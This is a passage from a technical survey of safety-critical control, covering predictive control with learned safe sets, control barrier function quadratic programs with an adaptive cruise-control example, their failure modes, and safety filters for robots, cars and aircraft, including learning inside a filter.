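When the solver fails, Lunardi and colleagues' controller continues with its last valid plan while it keeps trying to find a new one. If it has not found one by the time a new plan is needed, it follows a separate trajectory, computed from the predicted state in the safe set, that brings the robot to a stop.

This fallback requires only that the robot can stop safely from every state in the set and that the controller can compute the stop in time, so the set need not be invariant. For example, the cart's set could contain every state from which it can stop safely, except those less than half a metre from the wall. This set isn't invariant, because a cart half a metre from the wall and moving towards it at 1 m/s has to leave the set while braking. The cart still stops safely, a quarter of a metre from the wall.

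Lunardi and colleagues learned their set by choosing random arm positions and directions of motion, and computing the highest speed from which the arm can still stop within 45 steps. They trained a network to predict this speed and lowered its predictions by a fixed percentage as a safety margin. They then sampled 100,000 states near the edge of one such set. For 0.91% of them, the solver found no way to stay in the set. A weaker condition, which lets the arm leave the set as long as it can return within the horizon, failed for 0.62%. The weakest condition, which requires that a plan reaching the set at one step can be changed to reach it at a later step instead, failed for only 0.02%.

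One controller allows the arm to leave the safe set and return by moving the safety constraint along the plan. For example, if step 20 of the old plan was in the set, step 19 of the new plan must be too. The controller also tries to end the plan in the set but does not require it. When a later state is in the set again, the controller moves the strict requirement back towards the end of the plan.

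The main simulations used four joints of a Unitree Z1 arm, with 400 starting positions and steps of 5 ms. At a horizon of 15 steps, MPC without a terminal constraint failed in almost 70% of tasks. A controller required to plan a stop by the end of the horizon never failed, but at 45 steps its cost function was over 30% above the optimum. For the controllers with learned sets, the cost function was about 15% to 18% above the optimum. The learned-set controller with the moving constraint failed in fewer than 2% of tasks at 45 steps when the safety margin was above 30%.

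Lunardi and colleagues also tested a soft terminal constraint, which penalizes plans that end outside the safe set but still allows them. The solver can then return a plan even when the strict requirement is impossible to meet, but the robot may leave the set and later have no way to avoid a collision. At horizons of up to 30 steps, this controller failed more often than the three with strict constraints and a fallback.

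Computation time was less of a problem than in Wang and colleagues' study, partly because the solver improves the plan only once per time step. With the moving constraint, it computed 99% of plans in less than 4.8 ms. Computing a safe stop took 1.7 ms on average and less than 5 ms in 99.76% of cases.

In a hardware test, a person holding a box led the arm towards obstacles, and the arm violated no constraints. However, joint friction made direct feedback unreliable, so each new plan started from the state predicted by the previous plan rather than a measured state. The arm's built-in controller had to keep the joints close to those predictions.

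## Safety as a hard condition and regulation as a soft one

Predictive control needs a solver that can find a whole plan in time. Another kind of controller needs less computation because it chooses only the current input. It bases that choice on the current rates of change of two measures, one of the system's distance from its target and one of its margin of safety. Safety is a hard constraint and regulation is a soft one, so when they conflict, the controller gives up progress toward the target to keep the system safe.

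### Control Lyapunov and control barrier functions

A *control Lyapunov function* V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and in every state some permitted input achieves

dV/dt ≤ −cV

for a fixed rate c > 0. If the controller always picks such an input, V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct) and the system converges to the target. The Lyapunov function 1.618x² in the opening example belonged to one finished controller. A control Lyapunov function leaves the controller open, because any rule that satisfies the inequality will do.

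A *control barrier function* h is the counterpart for safety. In every state of the safe set, some permitted input achieves

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = kh. With k = 1 per second, a margin of 4 m may shrink at up to 4 m/s, a margin of 2 m at up to 2 m/s, and a margin of zero may not shrink at all. The choice of α therefore affects how early the controller slows the system down.

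A controller based on Nagumo's condition alone must change its input abruptly at the edge of the set, and Ames and colleagues note that the input may then chatter. Some older barrier conditions instead required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, so a robot that started 10 m from a wall could never move closer to it.

The new inequality keeps h from becoming negative if it holds in the safe set and just outside it, and if h starts at zero or above. If h were negative at some later time, there would be a last moment before that time when h was zero. Just after that moment, h and α(h) would both be negative, so dh/dt ≥ −α(h) > 0. But then h would be rising from zero and could not be negative. For α(h) = kh, the inequality also gives a lower bound on the margin, h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−kt), because the derivative of e^(kt)h is never negative.

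The same inequality requires h to rise wherever it is negative, so a system that starts slightly outside the set moves back toward it. Ames and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the set attracts nearby states.

Not every margin function is a control barrier function. The cart's distance d from the wall changes at the rate −v, which does not depend on the brakes, so the inequality restricts the speed but not the braking. Engineers often address this by applying the condition twice. They define a second margin, h₁ = dh/dt + k₁h, and require dh₁/dt ≥ −k₂h₁. For the cart, h₁ = k₁d − v. With k₁ = k₂ = 1, the cart's speed in metres per second may not exceed its distance in metres, and the required braking is 2v − d, which never exceeds 2 m/s² inside this set. At top speed the cart must therefore stay at least 2 m from the wall, although it can stop in 1 m. With k₁ = k₂ = 2, h₁ allows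 a gap of 1 m at top speed, but the inequality then requires braking at 4 m/s², twice what the brakes can deliver. The construction is guaranteed to work only if the input is unlimited.

### The quadratic program

In many machines the input enters the dynamics linearly, ẋ = F₀(x) + G(x)u. The rate of change of V is then ∇V · F₀ + ∇V · Gu, and the same formula holds for h. In any given state, both inequalities are therefore linear in u, and the controller can choose its input by solving

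minimise ‖u‖² + pδ² over u and δ

subject to dV/dt ≤ −cV + δ and dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

Here δ is the slack in the Lyapunov condition and p is the penalty weight on that slack. The barrier condition has no slack. A problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints is called a *quadratic program*, and computers solve small ones very quickly. Ames and colleagues report that controllers of this type have run 200 to 1,000 times a second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale-model cars.

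If the input is unlimited and always affects h, the program has a solution in every state, because some u satisfies the barrier condition and a large enough δ relaxes the regulation condition so that the same u satisfies it too. Ames and colleagues also prove that the chosen input then varies smoothly enough with the state for the system to have a unique trajectory. They could not guarantee this when the input was limited.

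The weight p affects how much effort the controller puts into reaching the target. Unlike with the reinforcement learning penalties described earlier, the controller must satisfy the barrier condition whatever the value of p.

### Adaptive cruise control

In the cruise-control example of Ames and colleagues, the driver has chosen a speed of 22 m/s. For the distance to the car in front, they use the rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be at least half the speed in km/h, which is 1.8 times the speed in m/s. The margin is

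h = D − 1.8v,

where D is the gap and v the car's speed. If the car accelerates at a and drag is ignored, the margin changes at the rate v_lead − v − 1.8a.

Suppose that the gap is 40 m, the car drives at 20 m/s and the car in front at 10 m/s. The margin is then 40 − 36 = 4 m. With α(h) = h, the barrier condition is

10 − 20 − 1.8a ≥ −4, or a ≤ −3.33 m/s².

For the speed goal, V = (v − 22)², which is 4 at present and changes at the rate 2(v − 22)a = −4a. With c = 10, the value in the paper, the Lyapunov condition is

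−4a ≤ −40 + δ.

Without slack, the car would have to accelerate at 10 m/s² or more. At −3.33 m/s² the left-hand side is 13.3, so the slack must be at least 53.3. With the paper's penalty weight of p = 100, the program makes the car brake at exactly 3.33 m/s². On an empty road, the car would accelerate at 9.99 m/s² with a slack of only 0.025.

Once the car has slowed to 10 m/s, it settles 18 m behind the other car, at the edge of the safe set. V is then 144, and the slack stays at 1,440 until the other car speeds up or leaves the lane. If the Lyapunov condition were also hard, the program would have no solution in this traffic.

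Ames and colleagues used a slightly different barrier in their simulation, −log(h/(1 + h)), which grows to infinity at the edge of the safe set. The controlled car started at 18 m/s, 150 m behind a lead car driving at 10 m/s. The controlled car reached its cruising speed when traffic allowed, slowed to the lead car's speed when necessary and always kept the required gap. But it braked and accelerated harder than passengers would find comfortable.

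### Including the braking limit in the safe set

A comfort limit of 0.25 g restricts braking to 2.45 m/s². In the example above, the barrier condition requires at least 3.33 m/s², so the program has no solution.

A better solver would not help. Even if the car brakes at its limit of 2.45 m/s² from now on, its margin falls to −2.36 m after 2.3 seconds, when it is 23.6 m behind the other car instead of the required 25.9 m. With this braking limit, the set h ≥ 0 is not control invariant, so h is not a control barrier function.

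The remedy is to include the braking limit in the safe set. Let B be the strongest permitted braking, and suppose that the car in front keeps its speed. If the gap is closing faster than 1.8B, which is 4.41 m/s here, the new margin is

b = D − 1.8v − (v − v_lead − 1.8B)²/(2B).

Otherwise b equals h. The last term is the margin the car will lose while braking. In the example this is 6.36 m, so the car needs a gap of 42.4 m instead of 36 m. Full braking keeps b constant while the gap is closing this fast, so a permitted input always exists. The new margin b is the safety value function for h, as d − v²/(2a) was for the cart.

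If the car in front may brake too, the gap has to be larger. Ames and colleagues construct two barriers for that case. One gives the maximal safe set if rolling resistance is ignored, and the other has a simpler formula but a smaller safe set. With either barrier, the simulated car stayed within the comfort limit and kept the required gap, but it started braking earlier than before and took longer to reach its cruising speed. The simpler barrier made it follow at a greater distance.

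The same approach keeps a car in its lane. A typical car in a US lane can move 0.9 m sideways from the centre before it reaches the edge. With sideways acceleration limited to 0.3 g, or 2.94 m/s², a car that is y metres from the centre and drifting outward at speed w has the margin

b = 0.9 − y − w²/(2 × 2.94).

This is the cart's formula with the lane edge in place of the wall. A car drifting at 1 m/s has to start correcting at least 17 cm before the edge. Both formulas come from the physics of their particular problems, and the 2017 paper leaves open how to find such barriers for general systems.

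### When constraints conflict

*Optimization-Based Safe Stabilizing Feedback With Guaranteed Region of Attraction* (Mestres and Cortés, 2023) calls V and h *compatible* at a state if a single input satisfies both inequalities there. In the cruise-control example, V and h are incompatible because V requires an acceleration of at least 10 m/s² and h allows at most −3.33 m/s².

Problems can remain even when the two functions are compatible throughout the safe set. Mestres and Cortés point to earlier counterexamples in which making both conditions hard led to an input that changed too abruptly for the usual theory to apply. With a slack variable, the system may fail to converge to its target however large the penalty p is.

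Safety requirements can also conflict with each other. Suppose a second car is following closely and its barrier requires an acceleration of at least −2 m/s². Each barrier can be satisfied alone, but no acceleration satisfies both. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, 2025) gives conditions under which a program with several barriers has a solution, assuming unlimited inputs. One is that the system stands still when the input is zero, so that no margin changes and a zero input satisfies every barrier condition inside the safe set. For systems that keep moving on their own, such as cars, the paper gives an algebraic test based on the gradients of V and the barriers. Passing the test guarantees a solution, but a program that fails it may still have one.

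If no input satisfies every condition, the controller needs an order of priority. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Safety-critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, replace the single program with three:

1. Find the smallest violation of the barrier condition that the input limits allow.
2. Keep that violation fixed and find the smallest slack in the Lyapunov condition.
3. Among the inputs that remain, choose the one closest to the command of a given nominal controller.

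Each of these programs always has a solution. In the cruise-control example with the comfort limit and the original margin h, the first program selects braking at 2.45 m/s², which misses the barrier condition by 1.59 m/s. The slack in the second program is 49.8, and the third program has only one feasible input. The car brakes as hard as the comfort limit allows, but its gap still falls 2.36 m short. Ranking finds the least harmful input available, but that input may not be enough to restore safety.

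The result depends on which limits the designer treats as hard. Brakes have a physical limit, but the comfort limit is a preference that could rank below the safe gap. If the car may exceed the comfort limit in an emergency, it keeps the required gap throughout and never has to brake harder than about 3.4 m/s² in this example. Xie and colleagues extend their method to any number of priority levels, with weights for requirements on the same level.

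Another way to avoid an unsolvable program is to relax the barrier condition to dh/dt ≥ −ωh and make ω a decision variable, with a penalty for deviating from a preferred value. With a margin of 4 m and the comfort limit, ω = 1.4 is enough. But the required ω grows without bound as the margin approaches zero, so the relaxed condition does not prevent the car from leaving the safe set.

If the car starts outside the safe set, the effect can be worse. The original condition would make h rise, but a negative ω allows h to fall further below zero. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a car that starts too close to another. The program with a strict barrier has no solution, while the relaxed version makes the car speed up and collide.

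### Safe but stuck

The slack allows progress toward the target to stop altogether. Behind a slow car this is the right outcome, but it can also happen when a free path to the target exists. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, demonstrate this with a point that moves in a plane and controls its velocity directly. Its target is (0, 0), and a round obstacle with a radius of 1.5 is centred at (0, 3). The Lyapunov function is

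V = ½(6x₁² + x₂²).

At (0, 4.5), the point touches the obstacle on the side facing away from the target. V falls fastest straight down, but the barrier condition rules out any downward movement, and moving sideways does not reduce V at first. The program's solution is therefore zero velocity, with a slack of about 10.1 for a convergence rate of c = 1.

Whether the point stays there after a small push depends on how V changes along the edge of the obstacle. At a small angle θ from the top of the circle, V is approximately 10.1 + 3.4θ², so it rises on both sides and the point slides back to (0, 4.5). V would have to reach 12.15 before the point could get around the obstacle. If both weights are 1, V is approximately 10.1 − 2.25θ², so even the smallest push sends the point around the obstacle and on to the target. With the weight on x₂ fixed at 1, the point slides back only if the weight on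 x₁ is above 3.

Reis and colleagues derive a general condition for this type of system by comparing the curvature of V with that of the barrier. The problem can occur even when the system does not start close to the obstacle. In their simulation, a run from (4, 4) also failed to reach the target.

A larger penalty p does not remove the resting point, because the velocity there is zero for every p. Mestres and Cortés propose a controller that replaces the slack with a reward for reducing V. Under certain conditions, a strong enough reward eliminates unwanted resting points, but it also requires larger inputs. The reward does not help at (0, 4.5), where the direction that reduces V points straight into the obstacle.

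Reis and colleagues address this by rotating V around the target as the system approaches the obstacle, so that reducing V leads the system around the obstacle. They prove that this removes all resting points on the edge of a convex obstacle, but not that the system reaches the target from every starting point. Every simulated run they show did reach the target, including runs from the starting points that had previously failed.

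Some unwanted resting points are unavoidable with an ordinary safety filter. In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) study filters that change the commands of a controller that would reach the target if there were no obstacle. They prove that in a plane with one bounded obstacle, the number of unwanted resting points is odd. If each is either stable or a *saddle*, which attracts the system from some directions and repels it in others, there is exactly one more saddle than stable points. The best case is a single saddle, which almost every trajectory avoids.

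The round-obstacle example fits this rule. With weights of 6 and 1, the stable point at (0, 4.5) lies between two saddles at about (1.37, 3.6) and (−1.37, 3.6). With equal weights, only the point at the top remains, and it is a saddle.

A system can also come to rest where the boundaries of several forbidden regions meet, as Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar show. For example, two overlapping obstacles can form a notch that faces away from the target. A robot that moves into the notch may be unable to get closer to the target without crossing one of the boundaries, even though neither obstacle alone would have stopped it.

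Sometimes the resting points form a continuous line. Mestres, Chen and colleagues give an example with the dynamics

ẋ₁ = −x₂ and ẋ₂ = x₁ − 2x₂ + u.

The target is (0, 0), and x₂ may not be negative when x₁ is between −2 and −1. But on that stretch, x₁ can rise toward zero only if x₂ is negative. If the system reaches x₂ = 0 there, the filter keeps x₂ from falling and x₁ stops changing. So every point on this part of the boundary is a resting point under any linear controller that would otherwise reach the target.

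### Endless circling and hidden growth

A system may also keep moving forever without reaching its target. In another example from Mestres, Chen and colleagues, the state has three variables and the forbidden region is a ball of radius 1 centred at (2, 0, 0). The system would spiral in to the origin if the ball were not there, but with the filter it can circle forever on the ball's surface, where x₁ = 2.4. No choice of α removes this *limit cycle*.

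Based on the equations, this cycle would probably rarely persist in practice because it is unstable. If the system is pushed slightly toward the side of the ball facing away from the target, it slides to (3, 0, 0) and stops there, while a push the other way gets it around the ball. The stable resting point at (3, 0, 0) is therefore the more serious problem.

Mestres, Chen and colleagues prove that, in two dimensions, a filter with α(h) = kh produces no limit cycles if k is large enough and the forbidden region has finitely many separate parts. Every bounded trajectory then ends at either the target or an unwanted resting point.

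Trajectories do not always stay bounded. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, give an example in which a variable outside the safety constraint grows without limit. The dynamics are

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = u and ẋ₃ = 3x₁ + x₂ + ax₃,

and the constraint is x₁ ≥ 0. An LQR controller without a filter brings the system to its target whether a is −1 or 1. With the filter, the system still reaches its target when a = −1. When a = 1, x₁ stays non-negative as required, but x₃ diverges.

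The barrier condition in this example keeps x₁ and 2x₁ + x₂ at zero or above. Their sum is 3x₁ + x₂, the term through which the controller influences x₃, so the controller can push x₃ up but never down. With a = 1, a positive x₃ grows at least as fast as eᵗ. If it starts at 1, it exceeds 22,000 after ten seconds. The unfiltered controller can prevent this growth because it may let x₁ become negative for a while.

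A less restrictive filter would not help if x₃ starts above x₁, because integrating the equation for x₃ shows that x₃ then diverges under every controller that keeps x₁ ≥ 0. If a large x₃ would damage the machine, the specification should include a limit on x₃, which would exclude these starting states from the maximal safe set.

Choi and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulated cart that balances a pole. The filter kept the pole within 60° of vertical, but the cart drifted away. They then designed a controller to also control the cart's motion while respecting the barrier condition. With a decay rate of 2 in that condition, the cart still drifted, but with a rate of 10, every variable stayed bounded.

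### Conditions that prevent these effects

Choi and colleagues trace the divergence to the *internal dynamics*, the part of the motion that the barrier and its rates of change do not describe. In a linear system with one input, they can guarantee that the state stays bounded only if the internal dynamics are stable on their own. This holds in the example when a = −1 but not when a = 1. In nonlinear systems, the controller may be able to stabilise the internal dynamics while satisfying the barrier condition. Under further assumptions, they can then construct a Lyapunov function that is compatible with the barrier, so the quadratic program needs no slack.

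Adding an actuator can also solve the problem. Choi and colleagues gave the three-variable system a second input that acts directly on x₃, which let them add a condition that stabilized x₃. The system then remained bounded even with a = 1.

*Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) gives tests that a designer can apply before running the controller. The tests cover linear systems with one linear constraint and a target inside the safe set. Such a system follows one set of linear equations when the filter leaves the command unchanged and another when it intervenes. The tests use the *eigenvalues* of the second set, which describe how fast the system's state grows or decays along particular directions. A positive real eigenvalue means steady exponential growth.

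- If any eigenvalue is real and positive, some trajectories are unbounded.
- If none is zero, the target is the only resting point exactly when the number of positive real eigenvalues is even.
- If all of them have negative real parts, and the product of the two matrices that describe the equations has no negative real eigenvalue, the system converges to its target from every starting point.

In the three-variable example, the filter applies u = −6x₁ − 5x₂ when it intervenes, and the eigenvalues are −2, −3 and a. When a = 1, one eigenvalue is positive, so the system has both unbounded trajectories and an unwanted resting point. For single-input systems, the results of the first two tests do not depend on the nominal controller or on α, so tuning them cannot fix the problem. The designer has to change the constraint or the machine.

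When the nominal controller is not fixed in advance, the third test can guide its design. Mestres, Mousavi and Ames search for a nominal controller and a single quadratic Lyapunov function that decreases under both sets of equations, a problem that standard software can solve. They also apply the test to a model of a mid-size aircraft flying at 25,000 feet, with the ailerons and rudder as inputs and the roll rate limited to 0.4 radians per second. An ordinary LQR controller passed, so the aircraft still converged to its commanded motion with the filter added.

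The tests are inconclusive when the eigenvalues indicate oscillations that grow while the filter is active, because the system may still recover whenever the filter stops intervening. Mestres, Mousavi and Ames simulated two three-variable systems of this kind, and one converged to its target while the other diverged.

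## Safety filters around a separately trained controller

A safety filter divides a specification between two components. The task controller issues commands to reach the goal efficiently, and the filter changes any that would take the system out of a safe set. The task controller can be a neural network, a conventional program or a person.

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at almost nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. A filter called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

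Dividing the work also makes safety easier to verify. Engineers only have to prove that the filter keeps the system safe whatever command it receives. The proof does not get harder if the task controller is more complex, and engineers do not have to repeat it when they replace that controller.

### Monitors and interventions

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides a filter into a monitor that measures risk, a fallback policy that supplies safe actions, and an intervention rule that determines when and how the fallback takes effect. The main types of filter differ in all three. The last column of the table shows how hard each type would brake the cart at 2 m/s and 1.1 m from the wall if the task controller did not brake and the filter acted every 0.1 s.

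| Type | Monitor | Intervention | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-based switching | Is the safety value V of the current state above zero? | Apply the safest control | None |
| Barrier condition | Would V fall too fast? | Apply the nearest input that respects the limit | 1.9 m/s² |
| Predictive filter | Can a safe plan start with this command? | Apply the first input of the safe plan that starts closest to the command | 1.0 m/s² |
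| Rollout of a backup policy | Would the backup policy still work after this command? | Apply the backup policy | 2 m/s² |

V is 0.1 m, meaning the cart can still stop, so the switching filter leaves the command unchanged. A tenth of a second later, the cart is 0.9 m from the wall but needs 1 m to stop.

The barrier filter limits how fast V may fall, as in the quadratic programs of the previous section. Oh, Lidard and colleagues use a version that needs no model of the dynamics. Let Q(x, u) be the smallest margin that will occur if the system applies u now and the safest controls afterwards. The filter solves

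minimise ‖u − u_task‖² subject to Q(x, u) ≥ βV(x),

where β is between 0 and 1. With the β = 0.9 used in the table, V may lose at most a tenth of its value per step. The cart would therefore start braking gently about 3 m from the wall, where the switching filter would wait until 1 m.

A predictive filter solves the planning problem of model predictive control with a different objective. The filter in *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) minimises ‖u₀ − u_task‖², the squared distance between the plan's first input and the input the task controller proposes, over all plans that respect the constraints and end in a terminal safe set. The rest of the plan is a safe backup, and by the shifted-plan argument another backup will exist at the next step. For the cart, braking at 1 m/s² for one step leaves just enough room for full braking afterwards.

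Such a filter keeps the system safe but does not bring it to a target if the task controller fails to. Milios and colleagues therefore limit a combined measure of the backup plan's distance from the target and its effort, and lower the limit at every step. The system then converges whatever the task controller commands, but the filter intervenes more.

The rollout filter simulates the command for one step and then applies the backup-policy test described earlier to the resulting state. If the cart rolled for one more step and then braked fully, it would end up 10 cm beyond the wall, so the filter brakes fully at once. For vehicles that cannot stop, Hobbs and colleagues suggest other safe endings, such as circling for an aeroplane or entering a safe orbit for a spacecraft. Engineers can easily update the simulation when conditions change, but its predictions become less accurate the longer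 it runs.

### Late switches and chattering

The switching filter in the table would let the cart hit the wall at about 0.6 m/s. In continuous time, it would brake exactly 1 m from the wall, but a digital filter can miss that moment between time steps. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) enlarges the trigger region to include every state from which the worst possible control and disturbance could make failure unavoidable within one time step. At top speed, the cart would then start to brake 1.2 m from the wall.

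Borquez simulated a small car crossing an enclosure with four round obstacles, using a task controller that did not account for them. Depending on the time between updates, 5 to 11 of 100 runs were safe with the original trigger and 67 to 86 with the larger trigger region. The remaining failures occurred because the value function is computed for a fallback control that can change continuously, while the simulated fallback could change only at each update. The filter did best with the longest interval, 0.4 s, probably because a longer interval produces a larger trigger region and so a wider margin.

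Switching filters can also *chatter*, alternating rapidly between the task controller and the fallback. If the task controller accelerates whenever it regains control, the filter soon has to brake again. Chattering wears out actuators and is unpleasant for passengers. Hobbs and colleagues list several remedies, such as blending the two commands near the boundary or returning control only after the system has regained a clear margin. Auto GCAS holds its recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

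*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) presents a filter designed to avoid intervening too often. The filter assesses each command by sampling many possible control sequences, and switches to a known safe input only when a safe continuation is unlikely to exist. A parameter limits how restrictive the filter can be.

### Which states trigger a backup policy

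A filter that relies on a backup policy can intervene even when the task controller would have stayed safe without it. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three such filters by the states in which each leaves the controller's command unchanged.

Backup CBF works with the set of states from which the backup policy can reach safety in a fixed time. It predicts the backup trajectory from the current state and changes the command if the margins along that trajectory would shrink too fast. Model Predictive Shielding (MPS), the rollout filter from the table, intervenes whenever the backup policy would fail if it took over one update later. The gatekeeper filter also checks later takeover times, up to a chosen horizon, and intervenes only if none of them works.

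Gatekeeper accepts every state that MPS accepts, because the takeover times it tries include one update later. It also accepts a state if Backup CBF leaves the command unchanged there and in all nearby states of its safe set. The task controller can then run for a short time without leaving that set, and the backup policy still works at the end of that time. This argument can fail at the edge of the region where Backup CBF is inactive.

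Later takeover times made a large difference in a simulated hallway. A robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s had to reach a goal while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at 3 m/s. The backup policy was to return to a pocket in the side wall, or to stay put if the robot was already at the goal. Partway to the goal, the robot could no longer get back to the pocket in time but could still reach the goal. Backup CBF and MPS kept sending it back. With gatekeeper, the robot waited for the obstacle to pass and then went to the goal, because the backup policy could keep it safe again once it arrived.

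In a second simulation, a car drove along a clear motorway lane with another vehicle in the next lane. The backup policy was to change to an empty lane further over. Backup CBF and MPS made this lane change although the car could simply have continued straight ahead. The table shows how much of the time each filter left the task controller's command unchanged, averaged over five trials:

| Filter | Hallway | Motorway |
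|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8%; goal not reached | 60.8%; goal reached |
| MPS | 55.3%; goal not reached | 67.5%; goal reached |
| gatekeeper | 87.5%; goal reached | 100%; goal reached |

The longer search took 10.9 ms per step in the hallway, compared with 1.3 ms for MPS, but testing the takeover times in parallel removed the difference. The greater drawback is the reliance on prediction. In the hallway, gatekeeper could accept a command based on a simulation up to 22 seconds long, so it needed predictions of the obstacle's position throughout that time. Kim and colleagues add that a poor backup policy makes all three filters intervene more, and that a short search horizon makes gatekeeper behave almost like MPS.

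### Learning inside a perfect filter

Unnecessary interventions suggest that a filter must reduce performance. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove that a *perfect* filter does not reduce the performance that a learner can eventually reach. They call an action safe if every state it can lead to is in the maximal safe set. In each state s of that set, a perfect filter φ turns a proposed action a into an action φ(s, a) such that

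- φ(s, a) is always safe, and
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

Treating the filter as part of the environment gives a *filtered Markov decision process*. The learner may propose any action a in state s, but the next state and the reward depend on the filter's output, φ(s, a).

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every training run starts in the maximal safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics, rewards and filter do not change over time. Under these assumptions, training never causes a failure, and a learning algorithm that converges in ordinary decision processes also converges in the filtered one. If the learned policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered process, then running the policy through the same filter gives a return within ε of the best safe policy's return.

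Safety during training follows directly from the first property of the filter. For the return, let R(s) be the highest expected return from state s. In the filtered process,

R(s) = max over all actions a of E[r(s, φ(s, a)) + γR(s′)].

In the original problem, where the learner may take only safe actions,

R(s) = max over safe actions a of E[r(s, a) + γR(s′)].

By the first property, φ(s, a) is always a safe action, and by the second, every safe action equals φ(s, a) for some a. Both maxima are therefore taken over the same set of actions. Since γ is below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the best return is the same in both problems. A policy trained in the filtered process also produces the same actions and rewards when it later runs through the same filter.

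The filter has to stay in place after training. The delivery robot from earlier can take safe route A or the riskier but more rewarding route B. A perfect filter replaces B with A, so the learner receives the same return whichever route it proposes. A policy that always proposes B is therefore optimal during training, but it would start to crash without the filter.

The theorem's other assumptions also matter. If the filter protects a smaller safe set, the learner can find only the best policy within that set. A cart barred from the last metre before the wall cannot learn to park half a metre from it. The barrier filter with β = 0.9 is not perfect either, because it makes a cart brake 2 m from the wall when rolling for another step would be safe. It would be perfect with β = 0 and an exact Q. A filter that improves during training also violates the theorem's assumptions, because it changes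 the environment.

### The Safety Gymnasium tests

In simulation, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with a two-wheeled car. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle without crossing the wall. The learner received 72 sensor readings in the first task and 40 in the second, far too many for a grid-based value function, so they trained neural networks to estimate the safety value function and a fallback policy, and built two filters from them.

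The value filter applied the fallback whenever the estimated safety value was too low. The rollout filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and accepted the action only if the car nearly stopped without a violation. Errors in the networks could make the rollout filter reject safe actions, but not accept an action that left the car no safe way to stop.

Both filters were used with a standard learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC). They were compared with SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the run, and with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which limits expected violations. Each method was trained with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps in the Goal task and 150,000 in the Circle task.

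The rollout filter had no violations in either task. The value filter had some, but fewer than SAC alone or CPO. Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much return as the unfiltered methods. In the Circle task, training with the rollout filter was also faster and reached the highest return, probably because the car spent less time on actions that would have driven it into the wall. CPO took much longer to converge. It eventually matched the others in the Goal task but stayed below the rollout filter in the Circle task.

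These results support the theorem's main conclusion, although neither filter was shown to be perfect. The violation counts cover only the training of the task policy, not the additional 2 million simulated steps used to train the fallback policy. Those steps presumably included many failures, because the fallback policy had to learn where failures begin. The rollout filter also had an accurate simulator of the car's world, which a physical robot would lack.

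### Filters that look only one step ahead

Critics object that a filter is short-sighted because it makes the smallest correction now, regardless of the corrections needed later. Suppose the cart is 2 m from the wall, moving towards it at 2 m/s, and its task controller never brakes. A perfect filter lets the cart roll for 1 m and then brakes at 2 m/s² for one second. Braking at 1 m/s² from the start would also stop the cart at the wall, after two seconds. If intervention is measured by the squared correction added up over time, the total is 4 for the late stop and 2 for the early one.

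Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, train a network to estimate C(x), the smallest total correction that a barrier-respecting policy will need from state x onward. Their filter keeps the barrier condition hard and adds a soft one:

C(x⁺) − C(x) + ‖u − u_task‖² ≤ η + δ.

Here x⁺ is the next state, η is a small tolerance and δ is a slack with a penalty. If C is exact, the left-hand side is the extra correction caused by choosing u instead of the best input. The filter may therefore change a command that is safe now to avoid larger corrections later. Errors in the network can make the filter less efficient but not less safe, because they do not affect the barrier condition.

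In simulations of a quadrotor flying around two spherical obstacles, the method's average total correction was roughly half that of an ordinary barrier filter. The tests covered 100 starting points not used in training, and three separately trained networks gave similar results. However, a smaller total correction does not necessarily mean a lower task cost, because the filter is still designed to follow the original controller.

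*Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (2026) modifies the filter's distance measure so that corrections that affect performance more count for more. If steering affects performance more than braking, the filter adjusts braking first. It still leaves safe commands unchanged, so it cannot begin a correction early.

The objection is much weaker for a policy that learns with the filter in place. If hard braking reduces the cart's reward, the policy learns to brake earlier instead of rolling to the last metre. A perfect filter leaves this early braking unchanged because it is safe. So the policy does the planning ahead, and the theorem guarantees no loss of performance in the long run. The theorem does not cover a controller designed without the filter, which may keep proposing unsafe actions and cause chattering.

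Redesigning the original controller can also help when a filter makes a well-behaved system stop short of its target or circle endlessly. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) adjusts the controller and the filter's settings together, using simulated trajectories of the filtered system. Throughout the tuning, the controller by itself still brings the system to its target. The method does not remove side effects that occur regardless of the tuning.

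Cao and colleagues describe a practical drawback of learning inside a filter. When the cart is 1 m from the wall at 2 m/s, the filter turns every proposal into full braking, so the learner cannot tell which proposals were closer to being safe. This can bias its value estimates and slow learning. The theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns the policy the learner eventually reaches, not how long learning takes. In the Safety Gymnasium tests, the benefit of avoiding useless crashes apparently outweighed any such effect.

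Cao and colleagues propose a gradual transition instead:

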